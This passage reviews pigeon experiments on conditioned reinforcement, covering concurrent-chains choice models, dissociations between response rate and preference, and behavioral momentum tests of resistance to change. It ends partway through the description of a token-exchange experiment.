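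Mazur (2004), in *Varying initial-link and terminal-link durations in concurrent-chains schedules*, ran two such experiments. In one, the delay on one key was always three times the delay on the other, and both grew longer across conditions. If the average initial wait is I and the delays are t and 3t, delay reduction predicts a preference of 1/2 + t/(2I), so preference should rise in a straight line as t increases. With an initial wait of 30 seconds, shorter delays of 6, 12 and 18 seconds should give preferences of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. The pigeons' preference rose along a curve, which agreed with the other two models. In the other experiment, the delays stayed at 2 and 12 seconds while the initial links varied. As the initial links grew longer, preference weakened but leveled off above 0.50. That favors Mazur's model, although no experiment can use infinitely long initial links, and a slow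 further decline would be hard to detect.

*Temporal context in concurrent chains* (Grace, 2004) reported the opposite result from a different range of conditions. Grace first varied the average terminal-link duration while keeping the ratio between the two schedules constant, and both models accounted for about 93% of the variance. Grace then fixed the parameters and predicted choice for more extreme values of Tt/Ti. The contextual choice model passed this test, but the hyperbolic value-added model did not. However, Grace had to alter the formula, and the version that did best replaces Tt/Ti with 2Tt/(Tt + Ti), which equals 1 when the two times are equal and can never exceed 2. This version still falls to zero when the initial links become very long, so it does not explain why Mazur's pigeons kept some preference.

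Grace's contextual choice model also mispredicts an effect of adding a third option. In *Two- versus three-alternative concurrent-chain schedules*, Mazur (2000) added a third key in alternate sessions and left the first two unchanged. Pigeons' preference for the shorter of the two original delays became stronger when the third key led to food immediately and weaker when it led to food after 30 seconds. Delay reduction explains both results, because the immediate option shortens the average wait for food and the slow one lengthens it. The contextual choice model predicts that the slow option should strengthen the preference, because a third timer reduces time in the initial links and a long delay adds time in the terminal links, which raises Tt/Ti.

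None of the three models allows for events outside the chains. Romanowich tested whether such events matter by alternating blocks of concurrent chains with blocks in which pecks at two other stimuli earned food quickly, slowly or at about the same rate as in the chains. Preference in the chains was 0.69 when the other stimuli earned food quickly and 0.66 when they earned it slowly, a difference too small to be reliable. In some of Romanowich's later experiments, preference became slightly stronger when more food was available outside the chains, but only if the pigeons had to peck for it. Goldshmidt, Lattal and Fantino had already found in 1998 that free food between trials did not affect preference. The context that matters seems to be mostly the wait that begins when the initial links appear.

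When the alternatives differ in more than delay, the length of the initial links can change which stimulus animals prefer, as well as the size of the preference. One experiment compared a terminal link with one food delivery to a terminal link with more than one, and some conditions added a delay after the food. In those conditions, pigeons often preferred the single delivery when the initial links were short and multiple deliveries when they were long. This fits research on self-control, in which animals choose more impulsively when the choice phase is short. An experimenter using the same test may therefore find either stimulus to be stronger, depending on the length of the initial links.

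### How often a stimulus comes on

A pigeon might also peck more at one key because its stimulus comes on more often, even if that stimulus is no stronger as a reinforcer. Concurrent chains can hardly separate the effects of frequency and strength. Every terminal link ends in food, so presenting a stimulus more often also means delivering food more often.

Fantino and colleagues (1991), in *Choice and conditioned reinforcement*, dealt with this by comparing chains with tandem schedules, which have the same requirements as chains but no change in key color when the terminal link begins. They shortened the initial link on one of the two keys in both kinds of schedule. Food then came sooner on that key in both, but a conditioned reinforcer appeared more often only in the chains. When the terminal links were equal, pigeons showed the same preference in chains and tandems, so the extra appearances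 of the light seemed to add nothing to the effect of the food. When the terminal links were unequal, preference was stronger in the chains. The lights evidently affected choice, but apparently by signaling which delay to food had begun.

Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez (2006), in *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate*, varied the frequency of a conditioned reinforcer without changing the food. The center key had periods of VI 90-second food and periods of extinction, as in the usual observing procedure, but there was an observing key on each side of it. During food periods, pecks at either side key occasionally turned on a 15-second signal for food, with an independent VI schedule for each key. Across conditions, the experimenters changed the share of signals that came from each side key.

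The pigeons pecked more at the side that produced the signal more often. The generalized matching law described their choices well:

log(B₁/B₂) = a × log(r₁/r₂) + log b

B₁ and B₂ are the rates of pecking on the two observing keys, r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which those pecks produce the signal, and b is side bias. The slope a measures how sensitive the pigeon's choice is to the relative signal rates. If a is 1 and there is no bias, a pigeon that gets three quarters of its signals from the left key makes three quarters of its observing pecks there. If a is 0, the relative signal rates have no effect on how it divides its pecks.

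Shahan and colleagues argue that the value of the signal also stayed constant, because the ratio of signal presentations to food deliveries without the signal did not change. Delay-reduction theory cannot explain the result because it has no term for the frequency of a conditioned reinforcer apart from food, whereas the models of Grace and Mazur do include the rates at which stimuli come on. Both side keys produced the same kind of signal, so a strong preference for one key was no evidence that its signal was the stronger reinforcer. In concurrent chains, the experimenter therefore needs to equalize access to the two terminal links before interpreting preference as relative strength.

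Shahan's results and Fantino's don't directly contradict each other. In the tandem comparison, the extra lights came with extra food, and the food may already have shifted choice as far as the lights could have. In the observing experiment, choice affected only the signals. Fantino and Romanowich had argued in *The effect of conditioned reinforcement rate on choice* that theories of concurrent chains do not need a separate term for the rate of conditioned reinforcement. Fantino later wrote that Shahan's experiment had reopened the question.

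The finding has been hard to extend to people. Morris, Vollmer and Dallery (2023), in *An evaluation of methods for studying the effects of conditioned reinforcement*, adapted the observing procedure for human subjects. In the version closest to the pigeon experiment, people seldom made observing responses and showed no preference between the two options. The researchers then added a penalty for responding, a separate response for changing sides, and further signals. Sensitivity was highest with all three, but the slope was still much lower than the pigeons', and the matching equation fitted the choices much less well. Morris and colleagues do not conclude from this that people are insensitive to conditioned reinforcement, because the right procedure for people may differ in ways nobody has yet found.

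### Taking a stimulus into a new pair

If choice measures a property of the stimulus itself, that property should stay the same when the experimenter pairs the stimulus with a different alternative. Grace and Savastano (1997), in *Transfer Tests of Stimulus Value in Concurrent Chains*, tested this with two sets of concurrent chains in the same sessions. One group of pigeons chose between VI 10 and VI 20 seconds in one set and between VI 20 and VI 40 seconds in the other. Another group chose between FI 8 and FI 16 seconds in one set and between FI 16 and FI 32 seconds in the other. Each pigeon therefore learned about two chains with the same terminal-link schedule (VI 20 or FI 16), one the worse option in its pair and the other the better.

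The experimenters then offered these two chains against each other. If a stimulus takes its value only from the food it signals, the pigeon should become indifferent. If the value also depends on the alternative during training, the pigeon should prefer the chain that used to be the better option. The size of the predicted preference depends on the initial links. With VI 60-second links, for example, a 20-second stimulus reduces the wait by 25 seconds in the first set, where T is 45, and by 40 seconds in the second, where T is 60. A pigeon that kept those values would make 40/65, or 62%, of its pecks on the chain from the second set.

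In six of the seven pigeons, choice moved fairly rapidly toward indifference, as equal values would predict. The pigeons did not start out indifferent, because they were used to pecking a lot at one of these initial links and less at the other. Some of the change could therefore have been new learning about two equal waits. Delay-reduction theory would also predict indifference once a pigeon had learned the average wait in the new pair, so the test counts against that theory only if a stimulus keeps the value it acquired in its old context.

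In a second experiment, Grace and Savastano reduced the problem of old habits. They trained pigeons with the same VI terminal links, then tested the terminal-link stimuli with initial links the pigeons had not seen before. The results were again consistent with the stimuli having equal value. In another study, published in 2000, they found that choice in transfer tests depended on the delay each stimulus signaled and not on the length of the initial link that preceded it in training. Together these experiments are good evidence that pigeons learn something about each stimulus that does not depend on the alternative and that carries over when they produce the stimulus in a new way. However, food still followed the stimuli during training, so the experiments do not show how long a preference would last after the food stopped.

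The 1997 experiment also tested how strongly each stimulus evoked pecking when it was present. The results did not agree with the choice results. Grace and Savastano conclude that something besides the value of a stimulus affects responding in transfer tests. The same may be true of choice probes between two keys that are already lit.

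## Why can the stimulus that keeps up more responding be the less preferred one?

Response rate is easier to measure than preference, because the experimenter needs only one key and a counter. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* gives examples of experiments that use rate to measure strength, often without making clear whether "strength" is just a summary word for rate or a hidden property that affects rate. The difference matters because a pigeon's rate of pecking depends on several things besides how good the food or the light is. If those things differ between two stimuli, the pigeon may peck more at the one it likes less.

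### What else response rate reflects

Some schedules reinforce fast responding, and others reinforce slow responding. Suppose a pigeon gets food only when it pecks at least ten seconds after its previous peck. Once it has learned this, it pecks at most six times a minute, however much it wants the food.

Ordinary schedules have milder effects of the same kind. On a VI 60-second schedule, the chance that a peck produces food rises from about 1.7% after a one-second pause to about 8% after a five-second pause, so the schedule favors pausing. On a ratio schedule, pausing only delays the food. Nevin and Grace credit Morse (1966) with separating such shaping effects from the strengthening effects of reinforcement. Logan had suggested in 1956 that fast and slow responses could count as different responses, rather than as strong and weak instances of the same one.

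Competing behavior can also reverse a ranking. In Herrnstein's equation, B = kr/(r + r₀), let k be 100 pecks a minute. If a red key brings 60 food deliveries an hour (r) and the other things the pigeon could do are worth 40 deliveries an hour (r₀), the predicted rate is 60 pecks a minute. If a green key brings only 40 deliveries an hour but the alternatives are worth just 10, the predicted rate is 80. The pigeon should therefore peck faster at green, even though red brings 50% more food.

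The equation also implies that rate becomes insensitive when food is plentiful. If the alternatives are worth 20 deliveries an hour, doubling the food from 180 to 360 deliveries an hour raises the predicted rate only from 90 to about 95 pecks a minute. (Nevin and Grace note that the equation itself fails at very high food rates.)

Finally, how fast animals respond can depend on what comes next in the session. In one experiment, four pigeons pecked on the same VI 5-minute schedule in each of four colors, with red always before yellow and green always before blue. The experimenters then changed the schedules in yellow and blue, one to extinction and the other to food once a minute on average. The pigeons pecked faster in the color that came before extinction, although its own schedule had not changed. When the experimenters swapped yellow and blue, the pigeons again pecked faster before extinction.

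This is an example of behavioral contrast, in which the response rate in one component changes in the opposite direction to the food rate in another. Nevin and Grace point out that blackouts between components can keep such interactions small.

### Brief stimuli that raise responding but not preference

In 1969 Richard Schuster published experiments that compared response rate with preference. Pigeons chose between two chains with identical VI 60-second initial links, and both terminal links delivered food on a VI 30-second schedule. In one terminal link, every eleventh peck also produced a brief stimulus that had been paired with food. If that stimulus was a conditioned reinforcer, it should have increased both pecking in that terminal link and preference for it.

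The pigeons pecked faster in the terminal link with the added stimuli, but all five preferred the terminal link without them. On average, they made only 39% of their initial-link pecks on the key that led to the added stimuli.

The faster pecking occurred while the terminal-link color was present, but it also produced the brief stimulus. This result bears directly on conditioned reinforcement, because a stimulus that increases the responses that produce it meets the usual definition of a reinforcer. The preference, however, was for or against the whole terminal link, including the color, the food, the brief stimuli and the work. Schuster's two measures ranked the terminal links in opposite orders, but they did not both measure the strength of the brief stimulus.

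The eleven-peck requirement complicates the result. Ratio schedules favor speed, so even a weak reinforcer might raise the rate considerably. Pigeons may also dislike having to peck fast. Fantino (1968), in *Effects of required rates of responding upon choice*, found that they avoided a schedule that required rapid pecking when the reinforcement was equal. Schuster's pigeons did not have to peck fast to get food, but the added schedule led them to.

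Nancy Squires tested this possibility in a 1972 dissertation by making the brief stimuli available on a VI 15-second schedule, with food on a VI 60-second schedule in both terminal links. The pigeons no longer avoided the terminal link with the added stimuli, but they did not systematically prefer it either. They also showed no systematic preference in a second experiment, where the brief stimuli had never accompanied food. Schuster's pigeons may therefore have been avoiding the ratio schedule. It is more certain that the added stimuli did not attract the pigeons, whether or not the stimuli had been paired with food.

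Fantino and Romanowich draw a similar conclusion in *The effect of conditioned reinforcement rate on choice*. They found that pigeons do not prefer a terminal link because it has more frequent conditioned reinforcers, and if anything prefer it less. They argue that this is because the added stimuli do not signal that food is closer or that the situation has improved. A pigeon pecking 110 times a minute in Schuster's experiment would produce ten brief stimuli a minute but get food only about twice, and it would be no closer to food after its eleventh peck than after its tenth. The color that begins the terminal link, however, does signal that the wait for food has become shorter.

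On this view, the brief stimuli were not conditioned reinforcers, so something else must explain why the pigeons pecked faster. But in another experiment, which divided a long schedule into parts, pigeons pecked faster in the early parts when each part ended with a brief stimulus that also accompanied food than when the stimulus never accompanied food or when there was no stimulus. This advantage shrank when the stimulus no longer depended on pecking. At least some of the extra pecking therefore occurred because pecks produced the stimulus, as expected if the stimulus reinforced pecking.

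A stimulus may thus reinforce the pecks that produce it without adding much to the value of the situation in which it occurs. That would also reconcile two results from experiments on observing responses. In the experiment by Shahan and colleagues, the pecks that measured choice produced food signals directly, and pigeons pecked more on whichever key produced them more often. In the experiment from Fantino's laboratory, the choice pecks only gave access to terminal links, where the pigeon could make observing responses to produce the signals. Those responses were effective more often in one link than in the other, but in the initial data from four pigeons, this difference did not affect preference.

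### Pigeons that respond in a way that costs them food

Vaughan (1987), in *Dissociation of value and response strength*, trained four pigeons on multiple schedules and then used the components as terminal links in concurrent chains. Faster pecking in the terminal links reduced the amount of food delivered for two of the birds and increased it for the other two. Vaughan also changed how fast each bird pecked by selectively reinforcing pauses between pecks that were longer or shorter than its current average.

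The two rules could conflict. Suppose a pigeon gets food twice a minute if it pecks 40 times a minute, but only once a minute if it pecks 80 times. It would get more food by pecking slowly. But if the schedule also makes pecks that follow shorter pauses than usual more likely to produce food, the pigeon speeds up. Its average pause is now shorter, so the schedule favors pecks after even shorter pauses, and the pigeon speeds up again. Each time it speeds up, its overall rate of food falls.

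When faster pecking brings more food, the conflict arises if the schedule favors long pauses. Two of the four combinations therefore push the bird toward less food, which is presumably why Vaughan found that the birds' pecking in the terminal links lowered their rate of food in half the cases. Yet their initial-link pecks showed that they preferred terminal links with more food, so they were sensitive to the difference.

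Vaughan used the result against maximization theory, which holds that animals distribute their behavior to get as much reinforcement as possible. A pigeon that maximized would have changed its pace. The result fits better with the view that food strengthens whatever the bird was doing just before the food arrived, even if doing more of it reduces the total amount of food. Four birds are too few to show how common such losses are, but a few clear cases are enough to show that pigeons do not always maximize.

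Vaughan measured response rate in the terminal links, where pecks earned food in the presence of the stimulus. Pecks in the initial links produced the terminal-link stimuli, and these pecks favored the stimuli that signaled more food, as any theory of conditioned reinforcement would predict. The experiment therefore gives no reason to doubt conditioned reinforcement, but it does show that response rate in the presence of a stimulus can be a poor measure of the stimulus's value. When fast pecking reduces food, ranking terminal links by response rate could put the less preferred one first.

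### The same schedule before extinction or before more food

In Schuster's and Vaughan's experiments, pecking had different consequences in the situations being compared. Ben Williams found that response rate and preference can disagree even without such a difference. In a 1991 experiment, pigeons got food on the same schedule during two target stimuli, but extinction always followed one and a richer schedule always followed the other. They pecked faster at the target that came before extinction. When Williams lit both targets together in occasional choice tests, the pigeons preferred the one that had come before the richer schedule.

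Williams (1992), in *Inverse relations between preference and contrast*, then studied the effects of extinction and the richer schedule separately, each against a target followed by an unchanged schedule:

| What followed the two targets | Response rate | Choice between the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or the same schedule | Rose for both, but more before extinction | No significant preference |
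| A richer schedule or the same schedule | Fell about equally for both | Preference for the target before the richer schedule |

Neither comparison alone shows the full reversal found in 1991. When extinction followed one target, the response rates differed but Williams detected no preference. When a richer schedule followed one target, the pigeons preferred that target but did not peck at it any faster or slower on average. The first result is weaker evidence because Williams might have missed a small preference. Still, the pigeons' response rates did not predict their choices in either case.

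This is a problem for theories that explain contrast by relative value. On these theories, a schedule is worth more by comparison when extinction follows it, so the pigeon pecks faster. But then the pigeon should also choose the stimulus for that schedule, and Williams's pigeons did not. Perhaps the target stimulus before the richer schedule gained value because it signaled that more food was coming. That would explain the choices, but not why pigeons peck faster before extinction.

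The pigeons' choices between two lighted keys did not merely reproduce their pecking habits. If the pigeons had simply carried over their response rates, they would have favored the target before extinction in 1991, but they did the opposite. In the 1992 comparison with a richer schedule, where response rates were equal, they would have been indifferent.

All of these measurements were taken while the target stimuli were already on. The pigeons pecked at the targets for food during training and chose between them in the choice tests, but they never had to peck to produce either one. Williams's experiments are therefore evidence against response rate as an index of value, but they don't show which target would have been the stronger conditioned reinforcer. An experimenter could test this by using the targets as terminal links and counting the pecks that produce them.

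### When response rate is still informative

If schedules shape response rate, one remedy is to keep that shaping constant. Nevin and Grace describe this remedy, which follows from Morse's distinction. When two conditions have the same rule for how responses produce food and differ only in how much food they provide, or how often, differences in average response rate should reflect the food's strengthening effect.

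*Neurons in the pigeon caudolateral nidopallium differentiate Pavlovian conditioned stimuli* reports an experiment with five pigeons that supports this reply. Each of five visual stimuli appeared for five seconds. Four signaled either a small or a large amount of food after either a short or a long delay, and the fifth signaled no food. The large amount was five or six seconds' access to food, and the small amount was 1 to 1.5 seconds. The pigeons did not have to peck to get food, so no reward rule favored fast pecking at one stimulus and slow pecking at another.

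In the great majority of 40 sessions, the pigeons pecked most at the stimulus that signaled a large amount of food after a short delay, followed by those that signaled a large amount after a long delay, a small amount after a short delay, a small amount after a long delay, and no food. The force of their pecks did not reliably indicate the value of the stimuli.

These results are somewhat tidier than an unselected sample would be, because the experimenters adjusted the amounts and delays for each bird until it responded differently to the stimuli, then trained it until its ranking was stable. But a stable ranking could have had any order, and the order that emerged makes sense, since more food ranked above less at the same delay and sooner ranked above later for the same amount. It is less obvious whether a large amount after a long delay is worth more than a small amount after a short one,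 and the pecking data alone are not enough to decide. The birds also pecked while the stimuli were present, so the pecks rank what the stimuli signal rather than how well each would reinforce a response that produced it.

Response rate and preference can also agree for more complicated schedules. In a 1958 dissertation, Lewis Gollub compared two schedules in which pigeons had to complete five one-minute intervals in a row to get food. The key changed color after each interval in one schedule and stayed the same color in the other. Pigeons pecked less on the schedule with color changes, and often stopped altogether in the first color, even though the changes might have been expected to act as extra conditioned reinforcers. In 1972 Duncan and Fantino gave pigeons a choice between a single interval and a chain of two intervals with the same total length. The pigeons strongly preferred the single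 interval, as one would have predicted from Gollub's response rates.

Besides keeping the payoff rule constant, the experimenter has to keep the neighboring components and the available alternatives the same. Williams's targets had identical schedules, but pigeons still pecked faster at one because of what came after it. Even with all of these held constant, response rate may not reflect a real difference, as happened when Keesey and Kling varied the amount of food on ordinary VI schedules.

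Response rate also has to be measured in the right part of the schedule. In a 1965 experiment, Fantino let four pigeons choose between a terminal link that always required 50 pecks for food and one that required either 1 peck or 99, with equal probability. They strongly preferred the variable requirement. Fantino then stopped the food, so that completing a terminal link only returned the pigeon to the initial links. The pigeons soon stopped pecking in the terminal links, but over four sessions without food they kept pecking in the initial links to enter the terminal links. When a pigeon was idle in a terminal link and the experimenter restarted the initial links by hand, it immediately began pecking again at a high rate. Judged by response rates in the terminal links, the terminal-link stimuli had lost almost all their effect, even though the pigeons were still pecking to produce them.

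## Does a better conditioned reinforcer make behavior harder to disrupt?

When pigeons keep pecking after the food stops, as they did in the initial links of Fantino's experiment, the stimulus that the pecks produce may sustain the pecking. But they might also persist because they have earned a lot of food in that situation, whatever else their pecks produce. These two causes are hard to separate because a stimulus that signals more food usually appears in a situation that provides more food.

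### The resistance test and the momentum equation

Most later experiments follow the pattern of Nevin's 1974 experiment, in which free food between components reduced pecking by a smaller proportion in the richer component. Nevin and Grace report that Nevin found the same result at several rates of free food. The logarithm of the proportion of pecking that remained fell roughly linearly as the rate of free food increased.

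Behavioral momentum theory holds that resistance to change depends on the rate of reinforcement in a stimulus situation, while response rate depends on the response's own payoff. A simple equation expresses the part about resistance:

log(Bx/B₀) = −x / r^b

B₀ is the baseline response rate and Bx is the rate during disruption, so the left side is the base-10 logarithm of the proportion of the baseline rate that remains. On the right, x is the force of the disruptor, r is the number of reinforcers per hour in the component, and b sets how much r matters. The theory's name comes from a comparison with physics. Response rate corresponds to the velocity of a moving body and r^b to its mass, and the same push slows a heavy body less than a light one.

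If x is 3 and b is 0.5, then at 120 reinforcers an hour, r^b is about 10.95, the logarithm is −0.27, and 53% of the baseline rate remains. At 30 reinforcers an hour, r^b is about 5.48, the logarithm is −0.55, and 28% remains. Doubling the disruptor's strength lowers these percentages to 28% and 8%. The baseline response rate does not appear on the right side of the equation, so a pigeon that pecks 80 times a minute should lose the same proportion of its responding as one that pecks 20 times a minute, if both get food equally often.

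Nobody can measure x directly. An experimenter who gives a pigeon 30 grams of grain before a session does not know whether x is 2 or 4, so the test compares two components in the same session. If x is the same in both, dividing one logarithm by the other cancels it and leaves only the ratio of the two reinforcement rates, raised to the power b. With rates of 120 and 30 reinforcers an hour and b at 0.5, the logarithm should fall twice as far in the leaner component, whatever the disruptor.

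Assuming an equal x is safest when the disruptor comes from outside the components, like a meal before the session. Extinction is a bigger change in the richer component because it takes more food away there. *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* allows for this in a version of the equation designed for clinical use. Its exponent is also 0.5, but the disruption grows with the time since reinforcement stopped and with the rate of reinforcement before it stopped.

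### Free food that slows behavior and makes it persist

If resistance depends on all the reinforcers in a situation, even food that a pigeon gets without pecking should make its pecking more persistent. Nevin and three colleagues tested this in 1990 in two experiments, which Craig and colleagues describe. In the first, pecks at a green key earned food once a minute on average. In one set of conditions, pecks at a red key earned food just as often, and extra food arrived while the key was red, whether or not the pigeon pecked.

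The pigeons pecked more slowly at red, presumably because food now depended less on pecking. But when the experimenters fed the birds before the session, or stopped all food, pecking declined less at red than at green. In another set of conditions, the pigeons got only one food delivery a minute at red, counting both earned and free food. Pecking was then about equally resistant to disruption in the two colors, even though pecking earned less of the food at red.

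The second experiment replaced the free food with food for pecking a different key. Two keys were lit at a time, and their color signaled the component. The experimenters measured the persistence of pecking on one of them, the target key.

| Color of the keys | Food per hour from the target key | Food per hour from the other key | Total | Resistance of target-key pecking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 15 | 45 | 60 | About the same as white |
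| Red | 15 | 0 | 15 | Lowest |
| White | 60 | 0 | 60 | About the same as green |

Pecks at the target key were reinforced at the same low rate at green and at red, but pecking persisted more at green. With x = 3 and b = 0.5, the equation gives a response rate of 41% of baseline when deliveries total 60 an hour and 17% when they total 15.

People can behave in the same way. Craig and colleagues describe an experiment in which two adults with developmental disabilities sorted colored utensils for coffee or popcorn, and the experimenters turned on a music channel to distract them. The music disrupted sorting less for the color that had come with extra, unearned reinforcers. Clinicians therefore have to be careful when they reinforce one behavior to replace another, because the new reinforcers may make the unwanted behavior less frequent but more persistent. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*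 says clinicians have documented this pattern.

Response rate and resistance are not completely separate. Podlesnik and Shahan (2008), in *Response-Reinforcer Relations and Resistance to Change*, kept the rate of food equal in two components but weakened its connection with pecking in one of them, either by delivering some of the food regardless of pecking or by delaying it. Resistance was similar in the two components or slightly lower where the connection was weaker. Reinforcement of the response itself may therefore add something to resistance, but much less than the total food in the situation does.

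Keeping the food equal in two components therefore means counting all of it, including food that the measured response does not produce.

### When food and the conditioned reinforcer changed together

The first relevant experiment seemed to show that better conditioned reinforcers make behavior more persistent. In 1981 Nevin, Mandell and Yarensky trained pigeons on two chain schedules that alternated between two keys. As Thrailkill describes it, pecks in each initial link produced a terminal link after an average of 40 seconds, and pecks in each terminal link produced food after an average of 40 more. The only planned difference was that the food lasted longer in one chain.

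The experimenters then fed the pigeons before the session or added another source of food. Pecking fell more in the initial links than in the terminal links. Pecking in both links fell less in the chain that ended with more food. Initial-link pecks produced only the terminal-link stimulus, so they may have been more persistent in that chain because the stimulus was a stronger conditioned reinforcer when it signaled more food.

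But the amount of food can affect resistance even without a chain. In *Resistance to extinction, generalization decrement, and conditioned reinforcement* (2008), pigeons pecked on equal VI 3-minute schedules in two components, one giving two seconds' access to food and the other eight. Extinction reduced pecking less in the eight-second component. The effect of amount seems less dependable in people. Costa and colleagues found that their participants' responding was more resistant to change when reinforcers came more often, but not systematically so when they were larger. A further problem with chains is that disruption also reduces the food a pigeon gets, because a pigeon that pecks less in the initial link reaches the terminal link later.

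Observing responses avoid this second problem because the pigeon gets its food whether or not it turns on the signals. In *The Resistance to Change of Observing*, Shahan, Magee and Dobberstein (2003) had pigeons make observing responses in two components, one with frequent food (rich) and one with less frequent food (lean). In each component, the responses turned on signals that showed whether the food schedule or extinction was in force. Observing was faster in the rich component and more resistant to disruption, both by feeding before the session and by free food between components.

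The signals in the rich component predicted more food, so they may have been stronger reinforcers. But the rich component also provided more food overall, and according to momentum theory, this alone would make any behavior in it more persistent. The experiment was about the effect of food rate on observing and could not separate that effect from the effect of the signals.

In another of its results, the more frequent behavior was again less persistent. Before any signal came on, the pigeons made more observing responses during periods of extinction than during periods with food, but disruption reduced observing more during the periods of extinction.

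### Different signals, equal food

In 2005 Shahan and Podlesnik varied how often the signals came on while keeping the rate of food the same. In both components of a multiple schedule, one-minute periods of extinction alternated with one-minute periods in which pecks earned food every 120 seconds on average. Observing responses produced a signal every 15 seconds on average in one component and every 60 seconds in the other.

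The pigeons made more observing responses in the component with more frequent signals. But when the experimenters fed them before the session or stopped providing food, observing fell by about the same proportion in both components. According to Thrailkill, Shahan and Podlesnik concluded that how fast the pigeons observed was affected by the frequency of the signals, while how persistently they did so depended on the food.

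A signal that comes on more often is not necessarily more valuable, so this experiment did not show what would happen if the signals differed in value. In *Conditioned Reinforcement Value and Resistance to Change*, Shahan and Podlesnik (2008) varied the value of the food signal in three experiments. The signal stayed on for 15 seconds each time a pigeon turned it on. Its value depended on how much better the signaled period was than the component as a whole.

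Their first experiment added free food to one component, at times unrelated to the signal. For example, if food periods make up half of a component and pecks earn food once a minute during those periods, the average wait for food is 120 seconds overall and 60 seconds during the signal, so the signal halves the wait. Adding free food once a minute throughout the component cuts the average wait to 40 seconds overall and 30 seconds during the signal, so the signal now shortens the wait by only a quarter. The component has three times as much food, but the signal is less informative and, on the delay-reduction account, less valuable.

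The second experiment made food periods more common in one component, which has a similar effect. If food periods make up nine tenths of the time instead of half, the pigeon gets more food but learns little from a signal for food, because food was already likely.

In the third experiment, the signals differed in value but the two components provided similar amounts of food. This is possible because rare periods with frequent food can provide as much food as common periods with less frequent food. For instance, a pigeon gets 30 deliveries an hour if food comes every 30 seconds for a quarter of the time, or every 60 seconds for half of the time. A signal for food shortens the average wait by three quarters in the first case and by half in the second.

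| What differed between components | Food in the component with the more valuable signal | Observing in that component | Resistance in that component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free food added to one | Less | Usually faster | Lower |
| Food periods more common in one | Less | Usually faster | Lower |
| Value of the signal only | Similar | Usually faster | No different |

In the first two experiments, observing was less resistant to change in the components where its rate was higher. Those experiments show that food matters more than the value of the signal, but the signal could still have had a small effect that the food outweighed. The third experiment and the one from 2005 are better evidence on whether it did, because food could not have masked the effect.

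The same kind of test did detect differences in the persistence of observing when the amount of food differed, and the pigeons' observing rates showed that they could tell the signals apart. The failure to find a difference is therefore probably not due to a crude test. If the value of a signal affects resistance at all, its effect must be small compared with that of food.

### Choice and resistance in the same pigeons

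Shahan and Podlesnik inferred the value of their signals from the schedules and from how fast pigeons made observing responses. In *Conditioned Reinforcing Value of the Sample Stimulus and Resistance to Change*, Hayashi (2009) also measured choice in the same birds that took the resistance tests.

Hayashi's pigeons worked on a memory task. In the initial link of each component, pecks at a white key occasionally produced a colored light, called the sample. The sample then went off, and after a delay of a tenth of a second to a few seconds, the pigeon got food for pecking whichever of two side keys had the same color. A bright or dim light in the chamber showed which component was in effect. Because the sample signaled that food was close, it could act as a conditioned reinforcer for the pecks that produced it. Its color also signaled which side key to peck.

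Two earlier experiments on this task had seemed to conflict. In 2000 Schaal, Odum and Shahan gradually lengthened the delay after the sample, and accuracy was more persistent in the component with the longer initial link, where food was less frequent. In 2003 Nevin and colleagues made food follow correct choices 80% of the time in one component and 20% in the other, and accuracy was more persistent where food was more frequent. Momentum theory explains only the second result. In both experiments, though, accuracy was more persistent in the component where the sample signaled a larger reduction in the wait for food. Both results would make sense if a more valuable sample made accuracy more persistent.

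In Hayashi's first experiment, four pigeons began with VI 20-second initial links in both components. Hayashi then lengthened the initial link in one component to VI 125 seconds for three of them, while the fourth ended with VI 313 and VI 8 seconds. A longer initial link makes food less frequent, but the sample then signals a greater improvement. To measure choice, Hayashi added occasional concurrent chains in which the pigeons could peck for a sample from either component.

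The pigeons generally came to prefer the sample from the component with the longer initial link, as delay reduction predicts. The measure was rather noisy. One bird preferred the other sample at first, even though the difference between the schedules was large. Another seemed to strongly prefer one sample, but when Hayashi moved that sample to the other side, the bird kept pecking the same side. The pigeons were also generally more accurate with the sample that signaled more improvement.

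Hayashi then fed the birds up to 40 grams of grain before each of five sessions and later stopped the food rewards altogether for three of the birds. In six of seven tests, pecking in the initial link persisted more in the component with more food and the less valuable sample. These pecks produced the sample, so if its value had been the main influence, they should have persisted more in the other component. Accuracy persisted more in the component with more food for one pigeon and showed no consistent difference for the other three.

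In the second experiment, Hayashi kept the initial links equal at VI 60 seconds and added free food to one of them, up to once every 15 seconds for two birds and once every 7.5 seconds for a third. This reduced the value of the sample without changing the time between memory trials, which can itself affect accuracy. Two of the three pigeons came to prefer the sample from the component without free food, while the third kept choosing the same side. All three pecked more slowly and chose less accurately in the component with free food.

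But the birds' behavior in that component was, if anything, harder to disrupt. Pecking held up better there in six of nine tests. Accuracy also held up better there in four of six tests in which Hayashi fed the birds beforehand or stopped all the food.

A different version of extinction gave the opposite result for accuracy. Hayashi stopped the food for correct choices but kept giving free food in the initial link. All three pigeons then stayed more accurate in the component without free food, and they completed more than 90% of the trials over 20 sessions. Hayashi suggests that the samples may have kept reinforcing the pecks that produced them. However, free food may have followed some of those pecks by chance and reinforced them too. Moving from plentiful free food to a trial with none may also have disturbed the birds' choices. The result is a reason to be cautious about the other tests,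 but it does little to show that a valuable sample protects accuracy.

For most of the birds in Hayashi's experiments, the sample stimulus that was worth more in a choice test did not make behavior more resistant to disruption. However, that sample always came with less food. Hayashi points out that the sample's value and the food might have had opposite effects that canceled out, to different degrees in different birds. The observing-response experiments that kept food equal avoid this problem, but they did not include a choice test.

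Hayashi also suggests that Schaal's result differed because lengthening the delay after the sample, unlike a meal before the session, changes the memory task itself. Disruptors of this kind do not always have the effects that momentum theory predicts. In 1993, for example, Cohen, Riley and Weigle gave free food during the components instead of between them, and found no systematic relation between resistance and the earlier rate of food.

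### Tokens and food at different times

In the observing experiments, pigeons earned food and turned on signals in the same component, so the effect of food on persistence could obscure any effect of the signals. Thrailkill tried to avoid this by having pigeons earn tokens in one part of the session and exchange them for food in another.

Nine pigeons pecked a key to produce tokens, which were yellow squares on a touchscreen. A red key and a green key alternated for 15 seconds each, and tokens became available every 5 seconds on average with one color and every 20 seconds with the other. A 30-second exchange period followed the two colors, and each peck at a token during this period delivered four food pellets. The pigeons received no food while the key was red or green.

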